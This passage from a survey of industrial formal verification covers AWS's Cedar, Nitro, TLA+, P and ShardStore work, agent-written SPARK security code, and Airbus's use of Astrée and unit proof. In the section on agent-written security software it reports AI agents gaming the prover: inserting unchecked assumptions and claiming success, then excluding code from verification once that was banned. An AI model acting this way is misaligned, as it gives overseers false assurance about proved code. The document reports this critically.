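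| Component | What the theorems are about | Size | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New authorization engine | Dafny implementation | 2,751 lines of implementation; 13,127 of specification, proof and library descriptions | The compiler to Java and the library descriptions are correct |
| Cedar | Lean model | 1,673 lines of model; 5,714 of proof | The Rust code, 15,693 lines, behaves like the model |
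| Nitro Isolation Engine | Rust code, in a restricted subset | About 330,000 lines of model and proof; AWS gives no figure for the Rust code | The Rust compiler and the hardware are correct |

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.4 lines of proof for each line of the model. This ratio is not comparable to the authorization engine's, which is almost five, because the Cedar proofs do not cover the code that customers run. Engineers wrote that code by hand in Rust. Every day they check that it gives the same answers as the model on millions of randomly generated policies and requests.

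The proofs cover properties such as the rule that a denial overrides any permission. The hardest proof concerned Cedar's validator, which checks policies for mistakes before anyone uses them. The engineers proved that a policy the validator accepts will never cause a type error, such as comparing two users as if they were numbers. While working on the model and its proofs, they found four bugs in the validator. One could make it run forever, and random testing had missed it because the inputs that trigger it are rare.

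Testing found 21 other bugs, some of them in the model. It also missed some bugs in the Rust code, including an error in the operator that checks membership, such as whether a user belongs to a group. A proof about the Rust code could have ruled out such errors. The team considered running the Lean code in production instead, but few developers know Lean, and developers would have had to debug the C code that Lean generates. The team also considered verifying the Rust code directly, but the tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library, and developers would probably have had to rewrite code in unnatural ways for each release.

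Those tools have since improved. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated parts of existing cryptographic programs into Lean and used AI provers for some of the proofs. The provers did well on routine steps, but people still had to design the specifications and find the loop invariants. The translation tools could not handle some functions, and one workaround was to rewrite them in a simpler form. The proof then applies to the rewritten version rather than the original, a gap like the one Cedar's engineers cover by testing.

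Cedar's main advantage over the old authorization engine was that its designers could still change the language, whereas the authorization team could not remove milliseconds from policies that customers had already written. An early version of Cedar had an operation that returned the length of a string. The model and the Rust code counted length differently, because a single visible character can consist of several bytes or several Unicode code points. The designers decided the operation would confuse users and removed it.

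### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS's Nitro Hypervisor has separated customers' virtual machines since 2017. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the hypervisor also contains device drivers and business logic, and its developers did not design it for verification. AWS therefore moved isolation into a new component beneath it, much as SeKVM's developers did with KCore. The old hypervisor still controls when virtual machines are created or moved, but it must use the new component for any operation that touches their data.

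The engineers designed this component for verification "from the first line of code" (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). They wrote it in a subset of Rust without some features that complicate proofs. They proved that the verified operations meet their specifications, always finish, and make no memory errors. They also proved confidentiality and integrity properties similar to SeKVM's.

The model and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000. Much of this text specifies the processor, the code and the security properties, according to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*. A ratio of these lines to lines of Rust code would therefore overstate the proof work, even if AWS published the size of the Rust code.

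In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. The proofs cover only part of the isolation engine and none of the larger hypervisor above it, so this description is easy to misread. The verified part includes the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues list managing PCI devices, such as network cards, and handling virtual interrupts among the functions still to be verified. The engineers proved the locks and other concurrency mechanisms correct separately, with different tools. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, which would allow them to check what the theorems mean and what they assume.

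### Security software written by agents

AI agents can now write both a new component and its proof. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) gave strategic direction and reviewed the results while agents wrote the code, specifications and proofs for a collection of security software. The software is written in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for verification. It includes encryption algorithms and programs for several secure communication protocols, such as SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers.

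The collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 proof obligations, which are statements the prover has to establish, such as that an index never falls outside its array. The prover established all of them. About a tenth of the obligations belong to a data structure that a person had written. For some components, including the AES encryption algorithm, the proofs show that the code computes the right function. For all the protocols and the encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers, they show little more than the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array.

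Philipp estimates that comparable verification by hand would have taken 20 to 40 times as much labour as supervising the agents. The estimate is based on one component, an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write a similar implementation and prove it free of run-time errors, while supervising the agents took about six hours. That is a factor of 40, which Philipp reduces to 20 to allow for reviewing the results and preparing the agents' instructions. An experienced developer might have been faster, and proving that the scheme computes the right function would have taken more work. The saving is probably large, but this comparison does not show how large it would be for other software or stronger properties.

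The prover also accepted code with serious defects:

- **FrodoKEM.** One function always packed two bits of a message into each number. This is correct for the smallest version of the scheme and wrong for the larger ones. Official test data for the larger versions exposed the error.
- **SSH.** The agent swapped two inputs in the formula for deriving encryption keys. The initial exchange with another computer still worked, because it did not depend on those keys. The first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation.
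- **Timing.** The proofs do not cover leaks through timing. Philipp used separate tools to test for them, but these cannot prove that there are none.

The agents sometimes evaded the prover as well. When one could not complete a proof, it inserted statements that the prover accepts without checking, then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent excluded parts of the code from verification. Banning all exclusions was impractical because some code, such as network connection handling, has to remain outside the proof. Human reviewers therefore have to check which parts the proof covers, as with the axiom that an agent added during the xv6 project.

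### Replacing zlib

The agents that wrote lean-zip also had an existing program to work from. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes the project as a conversion of zlib from C to Lean that passed the test suite. A team that replaced zlib with this version would remove many opportunities for memory errors, but would then depend on Lean's runtime.

The agent found the buffer overflow in that runtime without knowing that anyone had verified lean-zip, because kirancodes had removed the theorems and documentation. The faulty function allocates every byte array in Lean, and the error was in every version of Lean 4 released up to then. A team that replaced several libraries with verified Lean versions would have had the same flaw in the runtime they all relied on, but correcting it there once would have fixed it for all of them.

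Even a correct replacement can break other programs. Two compressors can turn the same data into different files that both decompress correctly. If another program checks that a compressed file is identical to an earlier one, it will reject the new compressor's output. The round-trip theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only the decompressed data.

### When cheap rewriting helps

Rewriting used to be a last resort, because a team had to write the whole component again and then prove it correct. With agents doing much of that work, rewriting can be a realistic option for a component that is hard to verify as it stands and too important to leave unverified. But agents also reduce the work of proving existing code correct, so easier rewriting is not always a reason to replace it. Claude's proof about the Linux kernel's zlib code, for example, did not require replacing the code.

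Proving properties of existing code has an advantage over replacing it that remains even if labour becomes cheaper. Engineers who want to show that an old program never crashes can prove just that and leave its other behaviour alone. If they replace the program, they have to reproduce everything users rely on, even if they only want to prove that the new one never crashes. A replacement can therefore require a much more complete specification than the guarantee does.

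Philipp's agents and the agents that wrote lean-zip had published standards to work from, along with test data and other implementations to compare against. The AWS team had to meet expectations that customers had formed over a decade, some of which were not documented. About a third of the team's effort went into testing, which would still have been necessary if agents had written the engine and proofs. Agents could have generated more tests and investigated differences faster, but the team would still have had to wait for unusual requests to appear in real traffic.

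The authorization engine was also unusually easy to compare with its replacement because it only returns an answer, so two versions can process the same request without affecting each other. If a component charges credit cards, engineers have to simulate the charges for one version, and the simulation may differ from the real payment system. Components whose results depend on timing, such as schedulers, are also harder to compare, because two correct versions may behave differently on the same inputs.

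When two versions differ, somebody has to decide which behaviour to keep. The AWS team preserved the old engine's treatment of milliseconds, whether it was deliberate or accidental, because changing it could have given someone access they should not have or locked out a legitimate user. An agent can find such a difference and write code for either behaviour, but it cannot tell from the old code which one users need.

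## Checking designs and running code at Amazon Web Services

The authorization engine that AWS spent four years replacing is small compared with S3, the company's storage service, which consists of more than 300 smaller services that hundreds of engineers work on every day. In the 2021 AWS post *How automated reasoning helps Amazon S3 innovate at scale*, two of those engineers say they hope to prove such systems correct one day. But they say that specifications are large and need experts to write them, and that automatic checking takes too much computing power. Most importantly, engineers would have to keep updating the specification and proof as the software changes. They estimate that a traditional proof can take up to ten times as much effort as building the system.

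AWS has therefore accepted weaker guarantees for most of its services. Its engineers check a model of the design, compare running code with a specification on millions of inputs, or prove a limited property of a small library. The tenfold estimate is probably out of date now that AI agents can write proofs, but a specification will probably still be hard to maintain when hundreds of people make changes that affect it.

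### Model checking a design

AWS engineers have used TLA+, a specification language based on set theory and logic, since 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 article by some of these engineers, explains their method. They first state the properties they want, such as "no committed data is ever lost" and "every request eventually gets a response". They then describe the design, usually in a few hundred lines, along with everything that can happen around it, including network errors, disk errors, crashes, data-centre failures and actions by human operators. A model checker called TLC explores every order in which these events can occur and checks whether any of them violates a property.

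TLC's search is exhaustive only for the model the engineers give it. They have to limit the model's size, for example to a few servers and a few pieces of data, and judge whether that is enough. TLC will miss a bug that appears only with more servers than the model includes.

One of the first successes was DynamoDB, a database service launched in 2012. The engineer who designed its replication had already tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, run long stress tests on real hardware, and written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs. The engineer then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. TLC, running on ten machines, found a bug that could lose data if failures and recovery steps interleaved with other work in a particular way. The shortest sequence of events that triggered it had 35 steps, so a tester would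 have been very unlikely to think of it.

Another engineer modelled an algorithm with a known bug that several reviews had missed and that was found only after months of testing. TLC found it in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but when the engineer added it to the model, TLC found another sequence of events that caused the same problem. A stronger fix passed the check. The article's claim that no other technique would have found some of the bugs is the engineers' judgement, but in this case reviewers had approved a fix that did not work. By 2015, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems.

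Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how they can know that the code implements the checked design. In their article, the AWS engineers answer, "we do not know". Showing this would take a refinement proof from design to code, which took the seL4 team about 11 person-years for a much smaller system. The AWS engineers argue that checking the design is still worthwhile, because a mistake in the code is very unlikely to cancel out a mistake in the design. They also turn invariants from the model into assertions that the program checks as it runs.

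A model of one component also leaves out the rest of the service. DynamoDB had a serious outage that AWS dates to 19 October 2025. AWS traced it to a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of concurrent operations, in the software that manages DynamoDB's internet addresses. The error left the service with an empty address record, which the automatic repair system failed to correct. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage also affected services that depend on DynamoDB, including launches of new virtual machines. Model checking is good at finding race conditions, but the early TLA+ work covered DynamoDB's replication and fault tolerance, not the address software, so it could not have exposed this one.

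Some failures involve no logical error. If a server slows down briefly, its clients may give up waiting and send their requests again, which adds to its load and slows it further. The system still makes progress, but too slowly to be useful. In 2015, the engineers knew of no feasible way to predict this behaviour from a model. Brooker and Desai consider such failures one of the most important causes of unavailability in cloud systems. They say that AWS increasingly studies them with simulations, sometimes reusing existing TLA+ models, but that the tools are still at an early stage.

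### P, and checking logs against the design

According to the 2015 article, engineers at every level could learn TLA+ and get useful results in two to three weeks. Ten years later, Brooker and Desai reported that many engineers struggled with it once it spread beyond the first teams. The estimate of two to three weeks probably reflects the enthusiasm of people who chose to learn it.

AWS has therefore been developing another language, P, since 2019. In P, engineers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages, which is close to how Amazon's developers already think about their services. They have used it for new services, such as the MemoryDB database, and for services that had been running for years, such as S3 and DynamoDB.

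S3 used to be eventually consistent, so after a customer replaced a file, other programs might still read the old version for a while. In 2020, AWS made it strongly consistent, so a read always returns the latest version. This required difficult changes to the index S3 uses to look up stored data. The engineers modelled the new protocol in P and removed several design bugs early in development. Although S3 was 14 years old, they were still designing the protocol and could change it freely. In that respect, they were more like the seL4 team than the engineers who verified PikeOS.

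P models also describe what running code should do. In 2023, AWS built PObserve, a tool that reads logs from tests or live systems and checks that the P specification allows the recorded events. This narrows the gap between design and code without a refinement proof. But PObserve checks only events that happened and were logged, and in a live system it finds a violation only after it has occurred.

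### ShardStore and its reference model

ShardStore stores customers' data on S3's disks. AWS wrote it to replace older software with the same interface. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* how they checked its 44,000 lines of Rust while other engineers were still designing it and releasing new versions.

For each component, Bornholt and colleagues wrote a reference model, a much simpler program that should give the same answers. For example, ShardStore finds data using an elaborate index spread across memory and disk, and the reference model for that index is a hash table, a standard structure for looking up values in memory. The models total only 450 lines. They wrote early versions in specialised modelling languages but switched to Rust so that ShardStore's engineers could maintain the models. The engineers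 also use the models as stand-ins for real components in ordinary tests, which gives them a reason to keep the models up to date.

A testing tool generates random sequences of operations, such as writes, reads and reboots, and runs each sequence on both the component and its model. After every operation, it compares their results and checks that they hold the same data. This tests refinement, but only on a sample of behaviours. The engineers run tens of millions of sequences before each release. They bias the tool towards keys it has already written, because reads of random keys would almost never find anything. They also bias it towards data sizes close to the size of a disk page, where bugs are common.

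When a sequence fails, the tool looks for a shorter one that also fails. In one case it reduced 61 operations, including nine crashes, to six operations and one crash.

ShardStore is allowed to lose recent data in a crash, so the engineers extended the tests to check two weaker properties. Anything ShardStore has reported as saved must still be readable after a crash. After a normal shutdown, ShardStore must report everything as saved. Without the second property, a program that never reported anything as saved would pass.

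These tests found a bug that depended on an unlikely coincidence. ShardStore puts a two-byte marker and a random identifier at the start of each chunk of data, and repeats the identifier at the end. In the failing test, the end of one chunk's identifier spilled onto a second disk page, and a crash lost that page. ShardStore then wrote a new chunk there, starting with the marker. The marker happened to match the lost bytes, so the damaged chunk appeared intact. A clean-up task therefore accepted the damaged chunk, but skipped over and discarded the new one, which ShardStore had already reported as saved. The developer found the bug before submitting the change for review. S3 keeps copies of data on several machines, so customers would probably not have lost anything, but repairing such damage is expensive.

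To check concurrent code, the engineers used Loom, which explores every possible interleaving of a small piece of code. Large tests can involve more than a million steps, far too many for Loom, so the engineers also wrote Shuttle, which tries interleavings at random. In one bug that Loom found, a background task had written new index data but not yet recorded its location. A second task, which was clearing that part of the disk, deleted the data because nothing seemed to refer to it.

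Bornholt and colleagues had no effective way to check crashes during concurrent operations, and they did not test what happens when the disk is full. They left performance and availability to other methods.

### What the ShardStore checks cost and caught

The checks stopped 16 issues from reaching customers. Five occurred in ordinary operation, five involved crashes and six involved concurrency. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* describes all 16 as bugs in ShardStore's code, but Bornholt and colleagues attribute two of them to the reference models.

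Two formal-methods experts worked on the project full-time for nine months and a third for three months, or 21 person-months. The models and checks came to about 8,900 lines, a fifth the length of the implementation. AWS says they added 13% to the implementation, but 13% is roughly their share of the whole code base, including ordinary tests. ShardStore's engineers, none of whom had used formal methods before, later took over most of the work. By 2021, they had been the last to edit 18% of the lines in the checks. According to slides for a talk about the project, *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key value Storage Node*, a third of the engineers had written their own models or checks.

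In both of its public accounts, AWS says the method provides "nearly all of the benefits" of formal proof. Nobody has measured this. Bornholt and colleagues are more cautious and say that a successful run means only that the checks did not find a bug. They knew of no bug that had reached customers because the checks missed it, but they describe one that the checks missed and a human reviewer caught. All the tests used such a large cache that they rarely ran the code that fetches data missing from it, and a change to that code contained a mistake. A proof would have had to cover that code no matter how rarely it ran. When the engineers made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug, and the team began measuring which parts of the code the tests reached.

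### Proofs about existing C libraries

AWS has also obtained proofs about small libraries that many of its services depend on. Engineers from AWS and Galois, a formal-methods company, worked on the cryptographic libraries s2n and AWS-LC. The s2n library implements TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, and AWS-LC contains heavily optimised code derived from OpenSSL, a widely used older library. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes a third project, which covered AWS C Common, a library of basic data structures for other AWS software.

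| | s2n | AWS-LC | AWS C Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code covered | Message authentication, random-number generation and the connection handshake | One encryption algorithm and one hashing algorithm | 171 functions in nine modules |
| Property | Code matches a specification | Code matches a specification and makes no memory errors | Mainly no memory errors or arithmetic overflow |
| Limits on size | Selected key and message sizes | Selected input sizes | Limited data structures where the search would not otherwise finish |
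| Labour | About 14 person-months | About 9 person-months | One engineer and two interns for 24 weeks |

For s2n and AWS-LC, a tool converts the code into a logical formula, and a solver checks that the code always gives the same result as the specification. In s2n, the code for message authentication has 103 lines of C and its specification has three, according to Galois' *Proving Amazon's s2n correct*. Work on the handshake exposed a bug, which the developers fixed.

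The s2n proofs run automatically whenever somebody proposes a change to the code, and the results appear next to those of the ordinary tests. The proofs ran 956 times in a little over a year, and the engineers had to update them by hand only three times. Many of these runs followed changes to code that the proofs did not cover, so relevant changes broke a proof more often than three times in 956. Even so, three manual updates in that period is very little work for a project under active development.

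The proofs need little maintenance because the engineers did not write out proof steps for the inside of each function, so the solver can repeat the comparison after somebody rewrites one. The engineers usually have to intervene only if a function's arguments or the data it uses change. The code covered also has much less shared state than a kernel, so one edit rarely disturbs a distant proof. The design of s2n also suited the proof, although the proof came later. Its developers had built it as a cleaner alternative to older TLS software, with the order of handshake messages laid out in explicit tables.

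The engineers keep deliberately faulty versions of the s2n code and check that the proofs fail on them, to guard against proofs that would pass on any code.

AWS-LC was harder to verify because nobody had written its code for that purpose. One step in its hashing algorithm combines three copies of a number, with the bits rotated by 28, 34 and 39 places. To save work, the code rotates by 5, 6 and 28 places in turn and combines the results as it goes. The solver could prove the two methods equivalent in isolation, but not within the complete algorithm. The engineers therefore supplied a set of such equations, had the solver prove each one, and used them to rewrite the formula until it resembled the specification.

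They changed none of the library's code. Any edit to mature cryptographic code could introduce a vulnerability, and the unmodified code keeps its existing certifications. These proofs also run automatically, in about half an hour, but the engineers expect the code to change so rarely that we can learn little from this about maintenance.

The verification team made substantial changes to AWS C Common. They used CBMC, a model checker for C, which unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and turns the program into a formula that has a solution only if some input breaks an assertion. CBMC also checks that no loop could run more times than it was unrolled. The team found 83 issues and rated only two of them as high severity. Of the 83, 57 were possible uses of a null pointer.

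One recurring problem was overflow when the library calculated how much memory a list needed. On a 32-bit machine, for example, a list of 2<sup>30</sup> + 1 four-byte items needs 2<sup>32</sup> + 4 bytes, but the result wraps around to 4. The team added functions for safe arithmetic and used them wherever CBMC reported a possible overflow. They also split the hash-table code into smaller functions that were easier to verify, and moved some functions that caused problems when building the proofs to separate files. The developers accepted all 24 sets of fixes, and two members of the verification team became the library's third and fifth most prolific contributors. The project began as post-hoc verification, but the team ended up changing the code and proofs together.

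Writing the specifications also raised questions that the code had left open. The developers disagreed at length about whether an empty list had to contain a null pointer or could contain any pointer. They put the agreed rule into the code as an assertion, so ordinary tests check it too. By August 2019, the developers had added 89 function contracts themselves.

The proofs run on every proposed change. Startup takes about six minutes, and half the proofs then finish in less than 88 seconds. A record of this work in Britain's 2021 research assessment, *Code Level Model-Checking in the Software Development Workflow*, reports more than 5,000 proof runs a day across Amazon's public C libraries and an operating system for small devices. Chong and colleagues do not say how often changes broke the proofs. They say that keeping proofs up to date after the verification team has moved on is an unsolved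 problem.

### Whether early formal work speeds delivery

AWS engineers have long argued that formal methods save time as well as prevent bugs. The 2015 article says that using TLA+ instead of informal proofs would probably have brought DynamoDB to market sooner. Brooker and Desai say that formal methods speed up development, and Antithesis' *Scaling Correctness*, a podcast episode with Brooker, presents faster delivery as a counterintuitive lesson of AWS's experience. These accounts are not independent, since Brooker contributed to all three and everyone who wrote the 2015 article worked for AWS. None of them compares delivery times with and without formal methods.

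The available measurements cover the speed of the software and of verification, not how quickly teams deliver software. In Aurora, another AWS database, modelling a protocol in P and TLA+ helped engineers reduce the network round trips needed to commit a distributed transaction from two to 1.5. Engineers also proved the correctness of optimisations that let one processor perform up to 94% more RSA encryption operations in the same time. Chong and colleagues report that a new team member verified 1,500 lines of operating-system code in a month, whereas two years earlier an expert had needed two months for 700 lines of firmware. This suggests that verification became faster, though the two pieces of code may not have been equally difficult.

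The claim is plausible for design models. A model takes a few weeks to write and can expose a mistake before anyone builds software around it. The team whose first fix failed in TLC had already spent months on testing, but it avoided implementing a change that would not have worked. However, the teams that adopted TLA+ tended to have unusually difficult concurrent algorithms, and a team with simpler software might spend as long on a model and find nothing.

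Proofs about code can also slow a team down, as fragile proofs did during the authorization project. The s2n proofs caused far less disruption, but they covered small, stable functions and took more than a person-year to write. Such work saves time overall only if it makes enough later changes safer or quicker, and AWS has not published figures that show whether it does.

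## Avionics, where certification shapes the code before it is analysed

AWS decides for itself how much evidence a service needs before customers rely on it, but an aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both agencies accept the DO-178C standard as the way to show that airborne software does what it should.

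The certification standard affects how engineers write avionics code long before anyone tries to prove anything about it. In the field's best-known result, an automatic tool proved that finished Airbus flight-control software was free of a whole class of errors. This was a retrofit in the sense that the proof came after the code was written, but the standard had already influenced how engineers wrote it.

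### Evidence for every requirement

DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Higher levels need more evidence. Engineers begin with the requirements for the whole system, derive high-level requirements for the software, and write low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They must be able to trace each requirement to the code and each piece of code to a requirement. Reviewers compare every document with the one it came from, and testers check the finished program against the high-level and low-level requirements, using normal and abnormal inputs.

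Testers also measure which parts of the code their tests reach. If no test reaches some of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or a programmer may have added something nobody asked for. Tests have to come from the requirements, so testers can't fix this by writing a test just to run that code.

Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, put verification at about 70% of the cost of developing Airbus's avionics software. The safety record is good, however. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that no deaths since 1992, when the previous version of the standard appeared, have been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. This excludes accidents caused by wrong requirements, and they add that errors in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code.

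Under the previous version, engineers could add proofs to their tests but needed special permission to replace any. A supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, called DO-333, now explains how a proof can take the place of a test. Measuring which lines a proof reaches would be pointless, since it covers every input, so the supplement requires four other checks:

- Engineers must prove each requirement in full and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can produce.
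- The requirements must specify an output for every input condition, and the conditions for every output.
- The program's outputs must depend only on the inputs that the design intends.
- Reviewers must look for code that corresponds to no requirement. They can't leave this to a formal tool, because no practical tool finds all such code without flooding them with false warnings.

None of these checks can reveal a requirement that nobody thought of. Most proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs machine code, so engineers also have to show that the compiler preserved the properties they proved. They still test the complete software on the real hardware.

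### Astrée and the A340

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's commands. In November 2003, a tool called Astrée proved that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. An arithmetic overflow, one type of run-time error, led to the destruction of the first Ariane 5 rocket (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019).

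The Airbus code was not written with Astrée in mind, and the researchers who built the tool could not change the code. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) explain in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* that modified code must be certified again at considerable cost. They could not even suggest an equivalent library function that was easier to analyse, and they had no access to the design from which Airbus had generated the code.

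Astrée uses abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact values of a variable with a simple description that includes all of them, such as a range. Suppose Astrée calculates that `i` lies between 0 and 10, and the program writes to position `i` of an array numbered 0 to 3. The range includes positions outside the array, so Astrée raises an alarm. If the range were 0 to 3, Astrée would prove the write safe in every possible run. For a loop, it enlarges the ranges, sometimes in big jumps, until another pass adds nothing new. The result is an invariant, the kind of statement that the engineers working on PikeOS had to write by hand.

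If its assumptions hold, Astrée finds every error of the kind it checks for. But it can also raise false alarms, because its descriptions of a program's possible values can include values that never occur. Someone has to examine each alarm, and Blanchet and colleagues estimate that a 5% false alarm rate on a few hundred thousand lines would mean several person-years of work.

Engineers also can't skip alarms that look harmless. After raising an alarm, Astrée continues its analysis as if the program had stopped whenever the error occurred. In the array example, a write past the end might set a neighbouring variable to zero. A later division by that variable would raise no alarm, because Astrée has already excluded the runs with the out-of-bounds write.

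### An analyser fitted to one family of programs

Blanchet and colleagues started with a more general analyser, which raised 1,200 false alarms on a program of 132,000 lines. They refined it using a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could treat every alarm as a weakness in the analyser. They traced alarms back to facts about the program that the analyser had missed or could not express, and then added a way to find or express them. This reduced the 1,200 alarms to 11, and to three on some versions of the program. Three additions show how closely the tool came to fit the code:

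- **Conditions stored for later.** Airbus's generated code often tests whether a number `X` is zero, stores the answer, and much later divides by `X` only if the stored answer was "no". Separate ranges for `X` and the answer lose the connection between them. Astrée therefore records a range for `X` under each possible answer.
- **Filters.** A digital filter smooths a signal by combining new readings with its own earlier outputs. If two successive outputs are plotted as a point, each cycle slightly rotates and shrinks the region where the point can be. The corners of a rotated rectangle stick out of the original one, so a description based on ranges grows until it triggers an alarm. An ellipse of the right shape contains its own rotated copy, so Astrée uses ellipses. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, point out that supplying the correct ranges by hand would not have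 helped, because the ranges alone are not an invariant.
- **Rounding errors.** In one of their examples, a value that should stay between −20 and 20 can grow by about one part in eight million on each cycle because of rounding. If the program ran for ever, Astrée could not limit it. But the engineers state that the program runs for at most 3.6 million cycles, which is ten hours at a hundred cycles per second, and Astrée proves that the value stays below 31.

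This effort was worthwhile because Airbus's programs are so similar. Control engineers draw diagrams of connected blocks, and a tool turns them into C. Each program is a single loop that reads the sensors, computes new outputs, sends them and waits for the next clock tick. It never allocates memory while running, rarely uses pointers, has no recursion, and runs its tasks in an order fixed in advance. seL4's designers accepted some similar restrictions, such as removing nearly all concurrency, to make their proof feasible, whereas Airbus's programs already had them because they are normal in safety-critical control software.

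Later programs were larger. The A380's flight-control code had a million lines, according to Cousot (2007). The table combines this figure with the analysis time reported by the IEEE Control Systems Society and with results from Cousot and colleagues.

| Program | Lines of C | Analysis time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control program | 70,000 | 46 minutes | 0 |
| A340 flight control | 132,000 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 0 |
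| Control program | 226,000 | 3 hours 57 minutes | 0 |
| Control program | 400,000 | 11 hours 48 minutes | 0 |
| A380 flight control | 1,000,000 | 14 hours | 0 |

The times come from different computers and versions of Astrée, so they do not show how analysis time grows with program size. All are short enough for engineers to repeat the analysis after every significant change.

### Getting to zero alarms at Airbus

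Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe how Airbus's own engineers, who were not experts in the method, analysed a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. Many came from one widely used operation for which Astrée calculated an output range about 200 times as wide as the input range. No existing setting could correct this, so the tool's developers added one, which reduced the alarms to 327.

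Many of the remaining alarms came from a function that interpolates between table entries. The engineers added a hint that made Astrée analyse each table position separately, which reduced the alarms to 11. Such hints can't make the proof wrong, because they only change how Astrée divides the analysis.

At least one of the 11 alarms was genuine. The code checked that two hardware registers each held at least 25, then read both again and divided by their sum. The hardware can change a register between the check and the second read, so Astrée could not rule out a sum of zero. A tester would have had to change both registers at exactly the right moment to expose the error. The engineers eventually removed all the alarms.

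The guarantee depends on facts that Astrée does not check, including the sensor ranges, the maximum running time and the short descriptions that the engineers wrote to replace functions such as sine. These are part of the trusted computing base. The guarantee covers only run-time errors, so a program that moved the rudder the wrong way could pass. Moy and Ledinot say that Airbus does not regard this kind of analysis as an alternative to testing.

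Astrée is less precise on programs that differ from the family it was built for. Delmas and Souyris also analysed software that reformats messages between aircraft systems, and had to change the tool again to remove a single false alarm. Avionics programs in which about a dozen tasks run concurrently and share memory differ much more from that family. Miné's *AstréeA* describes a version of the tool for such programs, which have more than 1.5 million lines each. The first prototype raised tens of thousands of alarms. After years of work there were still around a thousand, although Miné expected further improvement.

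The A340 result is therefore only limited evidence that large finished programs can be proved safe. The researchers verified the code after the fact and without changing it, but they relied on conventions its designers had followed from the start. They also chose a property that needs no written specification, because the rules of C already define what a run-time error is. They designed the analyser around the code, and could justify years of work on it because it would serve a whole series of aircraft.

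### Proofs in place of unit tests

Airbus has also replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport, a technique it calls unit proof. During detailed design, engineers write each low-level requirement as a precondition and postcondition. A programmer then writes the C function, and a proof tool checks that the function meets them. The technique predates DO-333, so Airbus had to get the regulators to accept it as an alternative method. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris (2006), in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, say that it changed only the design phase and the checking of individual units in the development process.

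*From 80% to 99%* (Correnson and Souyris, 2017) reports that the original tool, Caveat, depended on coding rules and on limits to how often two pointers could refer to the same memory. It also assumed that the code had no run-time errors, which engineers had to establish by other means. Unit proof is thus a form of co-designed verification, although the proof still comes after the code.

Brahmi and colleagues describe a later process in which engineers write all their designs in formal languages. One example is a function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. It must read the hardware's status register exactly once, then return "busy" if the busy bit is set, "error" if the busy bit is clear and the error bit is set, and "OK" if both are clear. These cases cover every combination of the two bits without overlapping, as DO-333 requires. The tools turn the requirement into a contract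 and automatically prove that the C code satisfies it. Requiring a single read would also have ruled out the mistake that Astrée found in the division.

Engineers can choose between proof and testing for each function without rewriting the requirement. Brahmi and colleagues estimate that unit proof can handle about 90% of the code, and about 90% of those proofs are automatic once someone supplies the loop invariants. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Brahmi and colleagues had no firm measurements yet but were confident of a 50% gain on the first two projects. Moy and Ledinot say that the earlier version of unit proof also took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier, but they do not say how much less.

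Dassault Aviation has published more specific figures for its Falcon business jets. Its engineers had been checking by hand that abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred conditions in the flight-control software, most of them limits on a variable's range. This took about a person-month per release. Moy and Ledinot report that an expert took about as long to set up an automatic analysis, which proved around 85% of the conditions by abstract interpretation and the rest with theorem provers. The analysis saved no time on the first release but roughly a person-month on each later one, until a major change to the algorithms required more expert help. These savings are relative to manual analysis because Dassault had never tested the conditions.

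In 2012, NASA commissioned Boeing and the avionics company Rockwell Collins to work out how manufacturers could apply the new DO-333 supplement, according to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*. *DO-333 Certification Case Studies*, by Cofer and Miller of Rockwell Collins, uses model checking, theorem proving and abstract interpretation on different parts of a two-channel flight guidance system. Because the system is a representative example and not a product, the study is better evidence of how to present a proof to a regulator than of what proof saves over testing.

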